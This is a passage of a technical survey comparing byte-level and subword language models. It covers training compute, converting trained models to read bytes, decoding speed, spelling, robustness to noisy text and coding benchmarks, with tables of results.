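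The byte models had a lower prediction loss than subword models with the same number of parameters. At 1 billion parameters, they also averaged 54.3% on 21 question-answering tasks, compared with 52.8% for the subword models. With equal training computation, however, the subword models had the lower loss. A byte model uses each parameter about 4.6 times as often on the same text, so comparing models of equal size favours byte models. The training recipe also favours them, because the subword models in this comparison did not use the four-at-a-time stage or the added vectors, which help subword models too, though less.

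The most informative test gives the subword model more computation without changing its tokens, by running each text through the same layers four times. This closes most of the gap in prediction loss, and the looped subword models beat the ordinary byte models at question answering. The general advantage of byte models over subword models of equal size therefore seems to come from extra computation rather than access to spelling.

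In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) also find that very small units are a poor choice when models use equal computation. They trained 988 BLT models with average patches of 1 to 12 bytes, and the best length was close to 4. They then trained ordinary models on single characters and on BPE tokens. The table gives the lowest bits per byte for three training budgets, which are measured in arithmetic operations. In the middle column, the tokenizer could not use 90% of its vocabulary, so its tokens were shorter.

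| Training budget | Single characters (1.01 bytes) | Reduced BPE (3.71 bytes) | BPE (4.57 bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.268 | 1.082 | 1.064 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.052 | 0.955 | 0.946 |
| 2 × 10²¹ | 0.903 | 0.847 | 0.848 |

The disadvantage of single characters shrinks from 19% to 6% as the budget grows, and at the largest budget the reduced vocabulary is slightly better than the full one. Limisiewicz and colleagues conclude that the best unit gets shorter as the budget grows. Extending their formulas to 10²⁵ operations, 5,000 times their largest budget, gives a best length of 2.4 bytes for BLT and 0.9 bytes for ordinary tokenizers. The second figure would make single bytes the best choice, but both are very uncertain because they are so far outside the data. The models learned from plain English, and the best length for code may be different.

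The two papers report different results on how much training text is best for a model of a given size. Limisiewicz and colleagues find that the best ratio is about 60 bytes of English text per parameter, whatever the length of the units. In *Byte Language Models*, the best byte models used about three times as much text per parameter as the best subword models. Part of the difference may come from the four-at-a-time stage, which reduces the compute needed to read text.

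### Converting a finished model

Developers can also start from a trained subword model, which takes much less compute than training from scratch. Pagnoni and colleagues used the layers of Llama 3.1 8B for BLT's large transformer and continued training. The resulting model solved 34.2% of HumanEval, compared with 7.3% for a BLT trained from scratch on the same data.

Minixhofer and colleagues turned Olmo 3 7B into a byte-level model called Bolmo, using less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. They first froze the large network and trained a new encoder, decoder and boundary predictor to imitate the old tokenizer. Then they trained everything together.

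Imitating a tokenizer is difficult because it uses later text to place its boundaries. In one of the paper's examples, "Wor" is a token in "Hello Wor!" but not in "Hello World!". Bolmo's predictor therefore looks one byte ahead when it reads a prompt, which is enough to match more than 99% of the tokenizer's decisions. When Bolmo writes, it can't look ahead, so it marks the end of each patch itself by choosing from 512 symbols, which are the 256 byte values with and without a boundary. Bolmo also still uses the old vocabulary as an aid, adding the vector of the longest old token that ends at a byte to that byte's own vector.

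In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, without patches. Its BPE vocabulary already included the 256 single bytes, so they deleted all the merges and kept 384 of 248,320 entries. They trained the network for 178.6 hours on eight data-centre GPUs. The converted model, LD3-base, showed no measurable loss on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 but lost about 4.5 points on a Chinese exam benchmark.

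The converted model also lost knowledge that the old model had attached to single tokens. Most Chinese characters were one token and are now three bytes. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy at choosing a character with the same pronunciation fell from 96.5% to 57.5%.

LD3-base is slower than the original because its sequences are longer. On the same GPU, it wrote about a quarter as many Chinese characters per second and took 6.5 times as long to read 64 kilobytes of text. The full set of benchmarks took 36 hours instead of less than 8.

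### Writing several bytes at once

Many bytes are easy to predict. In *Byte Language Models*, the 1-billion-parameter model had a loss of less than 0.1 bits on 57% of the text's bytes, and most of the difficulty was at the start of words and similar units. A small model can therefore draft the next few bytes, and the large model can check them in one pass. With a 200-million-parameter draft model, the large model accepted 9.5 bytes per pass, as much text as with subword models. This was a simulation on existing text, and the small model still had to take a step for every byte.

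Zhang and colleagues trained a draft component for LD3-base that got 5.7 bytes accepted per pass. It made the model 3.3 times as fast for one user and 1.8 times as fast for 16 at once, but the two together did not fit on one GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory.

*Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026) presents three variants of BLT and estimates that all three can cut its memory traffic during generation by more than half. In the first, the small decoder keeps writing past the end of its patch, and the full model then checks the result. The second generates a block of bytes in parallel. The third does the same and then checks the block.

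### Spelling and noisy text

A model does not learn to edit single bytes just by reading them. This table shows the accuracy of three pairs of models on two CUTE tasks. Only the third pair had been trained on such tasks beforehand.

| Models | Inserting a letter: tokens (%) | Inserting a letter: bytes (%) | Replacing a letter: tokens (%) | Replacing a letter: bytes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 design and BLT, 8B | 7.5 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 48.7 |
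| Qwen3.8-27B and LD3-base | 21.2 | 44.2 | 37.2 | 71.2 |
| *Byte Language Models*, 1B, after practice | 23.2 | 99.2 | 25.3 | 99.5 |

BLT was no better than the token model at inserting letters, even though it reads every letter. After task-specific training, a byte model one-eighth the size of BLT made almost no insertion errors, while the subword model with the same training still failed three times out of four. Averaged over all tasks, the 1-billion-parameter byte model scored 99.56% and the subword model 76.44%.

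The same subword model inserted letters correctly 92.2% of the time when the words were random strings, which split into short tokens. It had evidently learned the operation but could not apply it inside long tokens. This result is some of the clearest evidence that tokenization causes character errors.

BLT's overall lead on CUTE, 54.1% to 27.5%, is less reliable. The token model scored only 1.1% on spelling out words, but Hiraoka and Inui got 94.4% from a similar Llama model with a different prompt. Pagnoni and colleagues concede that better prompts might help the token models. Step-by-step reasoning nearly closed the gap between the two 27-billion-parameter models, with the byte model scoring 91.2% and the token model 89.4%.

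Results are more consistent on noisy input. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short text. Pagnoni and colleagues damaged that text in five ways, and Hwang and colleagues repeated the test with H-Net.

| Change to the text | Llama 3 design, 8B (%) | BLT, 8B (%) | Transformer, 1.3B (%) | H-Net, 1.6B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 80.6 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 77.3 | 43.0 | 61.7 |
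| Random capitals | 55.3 | 65.7 | 28.0 | 44.1 |
| Some characters repeated | 57.0 | 66.6 | 28.5 | 33.0 |
| One character in ten missing | 53.8 | 58.2 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Capitals with spaces between them | 45.6 | 57.9 | 31.6 | 31.1 |

H-Net's largest gains were on text in capitals. A byte-level model can relate `area` to `AREA` by learning 26 pairs of letters, while a subword model has to learn the relation separately for many tokens. This suggests that byte-level models might handle TokDrift's naming rules better, but HellaSwag is English prose, so the result is weak evidence about spacing in code, such as `( )` or a space after a dot.

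MambaByte shows how such results can mislead. It and the token-based transformer with the same computation both averaged 30.9% under noise. MambaByte's score dropped less, but mainly because it was lower on clean text, at 42.0% against the transformer's 54.5%.

### Code and coding agents

| Byte model | Comparison model | Test | Bytes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLT, 8B | Llama 3 design, same data | HumanEval (%) | 35.4 | 31.1 |
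| BLT, 8B | Llama 3 design, same data | MBPP (%) | 41.8 | 40.2 |
| BLT from Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | HumanEval (%) | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| BLT from Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | MBPP (%) | 38.2 | 47.2 |
| LD3-base | Qwen3.8-27B | HumanEval+, no reasoning (%) | 90.2 | 92.7 |
| LD3-base | Qwen3.8-27B | HumanEval+, reasoning (%) | 88.4 | 90.2 |
| H-Net, two stages | Transformer, same computation | Bits per byte on GitHub code | 0.316 | 0.338 |

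(HumanEval+ is HumanEval with stricter tests.) BLT leads on HumanEval by seven of 164 tasks, but Pagnoni and colleagues lowered its entropy threshold for these tests, which improves scores but takes more computation. LD3-base's losses are within the margin of error. Minixhofer and colleagues report that Bolmo outscores Olmo 3 on average across several coding tasks. Overall, the byte-level models and the token-based models perform about equally well on code.

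H-Net's result on code measures prediction, not whether programs work. Its learned boundaries did no better than a fixed rule that starts a chunk after spaces and punctuation, which also scored 0.316. That rule splits code roughly where a lexer would. The gain over tokens could come from a deeper main network rather than better boundaries. Chunks averaged more than seven bytes, compared with 3.6 for tokens, and the compute this saved allowed the main network to have 28 layers in the learned version and 40 in the fixed one, compared with 13 in the transformer.

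None of the tests in the table involves editing existing files or running commands. LD3-base, with about 24 billion parameters in its language part, comes closest to a byte-level coding agent. Its training data included 88,743 turns from coding sessions and many conversations with tool calls, but Zhang and colleagues did not benchmark it on an agent task. They trained it on windows of 64 and then 16 kilobytes (about 16,000 and 4,000 tokens), and many agent sessions are much longer.

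One of their tests does resemble the copying that an exact-match edit requires. Both models had to repeat lists totaling 24,252 Chinese characters, including rare ones. The original model got three characters wrong, and LD3-base got one wrong.

*Byte Language Models* examined how a byte model copies text. In the middle layers, several consecutive letters drew on the same few positions in the original text, near the ends of words, even when the text had no spaces. The model had formed something like tokens by itself, but unlike a tokenizer, it could still use the individual bytes in its other layers.

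Byte models also need their own safeguards. LD3-base sometimes got stuck in loops, and it could write the first byte of a character without the rest. Zhang and colleagues added software that permits only valid UTF-8 at each step. In one configuration, this software lagged one byte behind the model and blocked the correct bytes, causing the error it was meant to prevent. Constrained decoding would be simpler with bytes, though, because a byte, unlike a token, can't finish a name and add several symbols at once.

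### Errors that remain with bytes

A byte-level model receives curly and straight apostrophes as different bytes. But the Claude model in the Cursor report could also tell the two marks apart, and it still wrote the straight one. If a model has learned in training to prefer straight marks, reading bytes will not change that preference.

Converting a model to read bytes may even preserve a habit of straightening quotation marks. Zhang and colleagues had the original Qwen model write all the answers in the dialogues that LD3-base learned from, because answers from other sources had damaged the abilities of earlier models. LD3-base would have learned any such habit from Qwen's answers. In its one mistake in reciting characters, it also substituted one character for another, using a similar-looking character from earlier in the same list.

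Models that read bytes, like those that read tokens, can handle input badly if it was rare in their training data. According to *Byte Language Models*, H-Net's worst predictions were for tabs, line breaks, carriage returns, `{` and `}`. H-Net was trained on filtered web pages, and the filter had probably removed most pages containing `{` and converted tabs to spaces.

Escaping should become somewhat easier, because each backslash is its own unit and the model doesn't need to know how many a token contains. The model still has to work out that five backslashes in a Python program become 14 in a JSON tool call. Counting also remains a weakness. On four tasks that involved counting, locating or reversing Chinese characters, LD3-base scored 25% to 37% without reasoning, while the original scored 6% to 23%.

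Some failures in agent tools come from changes to text that don't appear in the model's input. If a harness shows tabs as spaces, a byte-level model reads spaces. If an editor deletes trailing whitespace when it saves a file, an exact-match edit will fail even though the model quotes its earlier text exactly. The model then has to read the file again, which takes several times as much computation as it would for a subword model of the same size.
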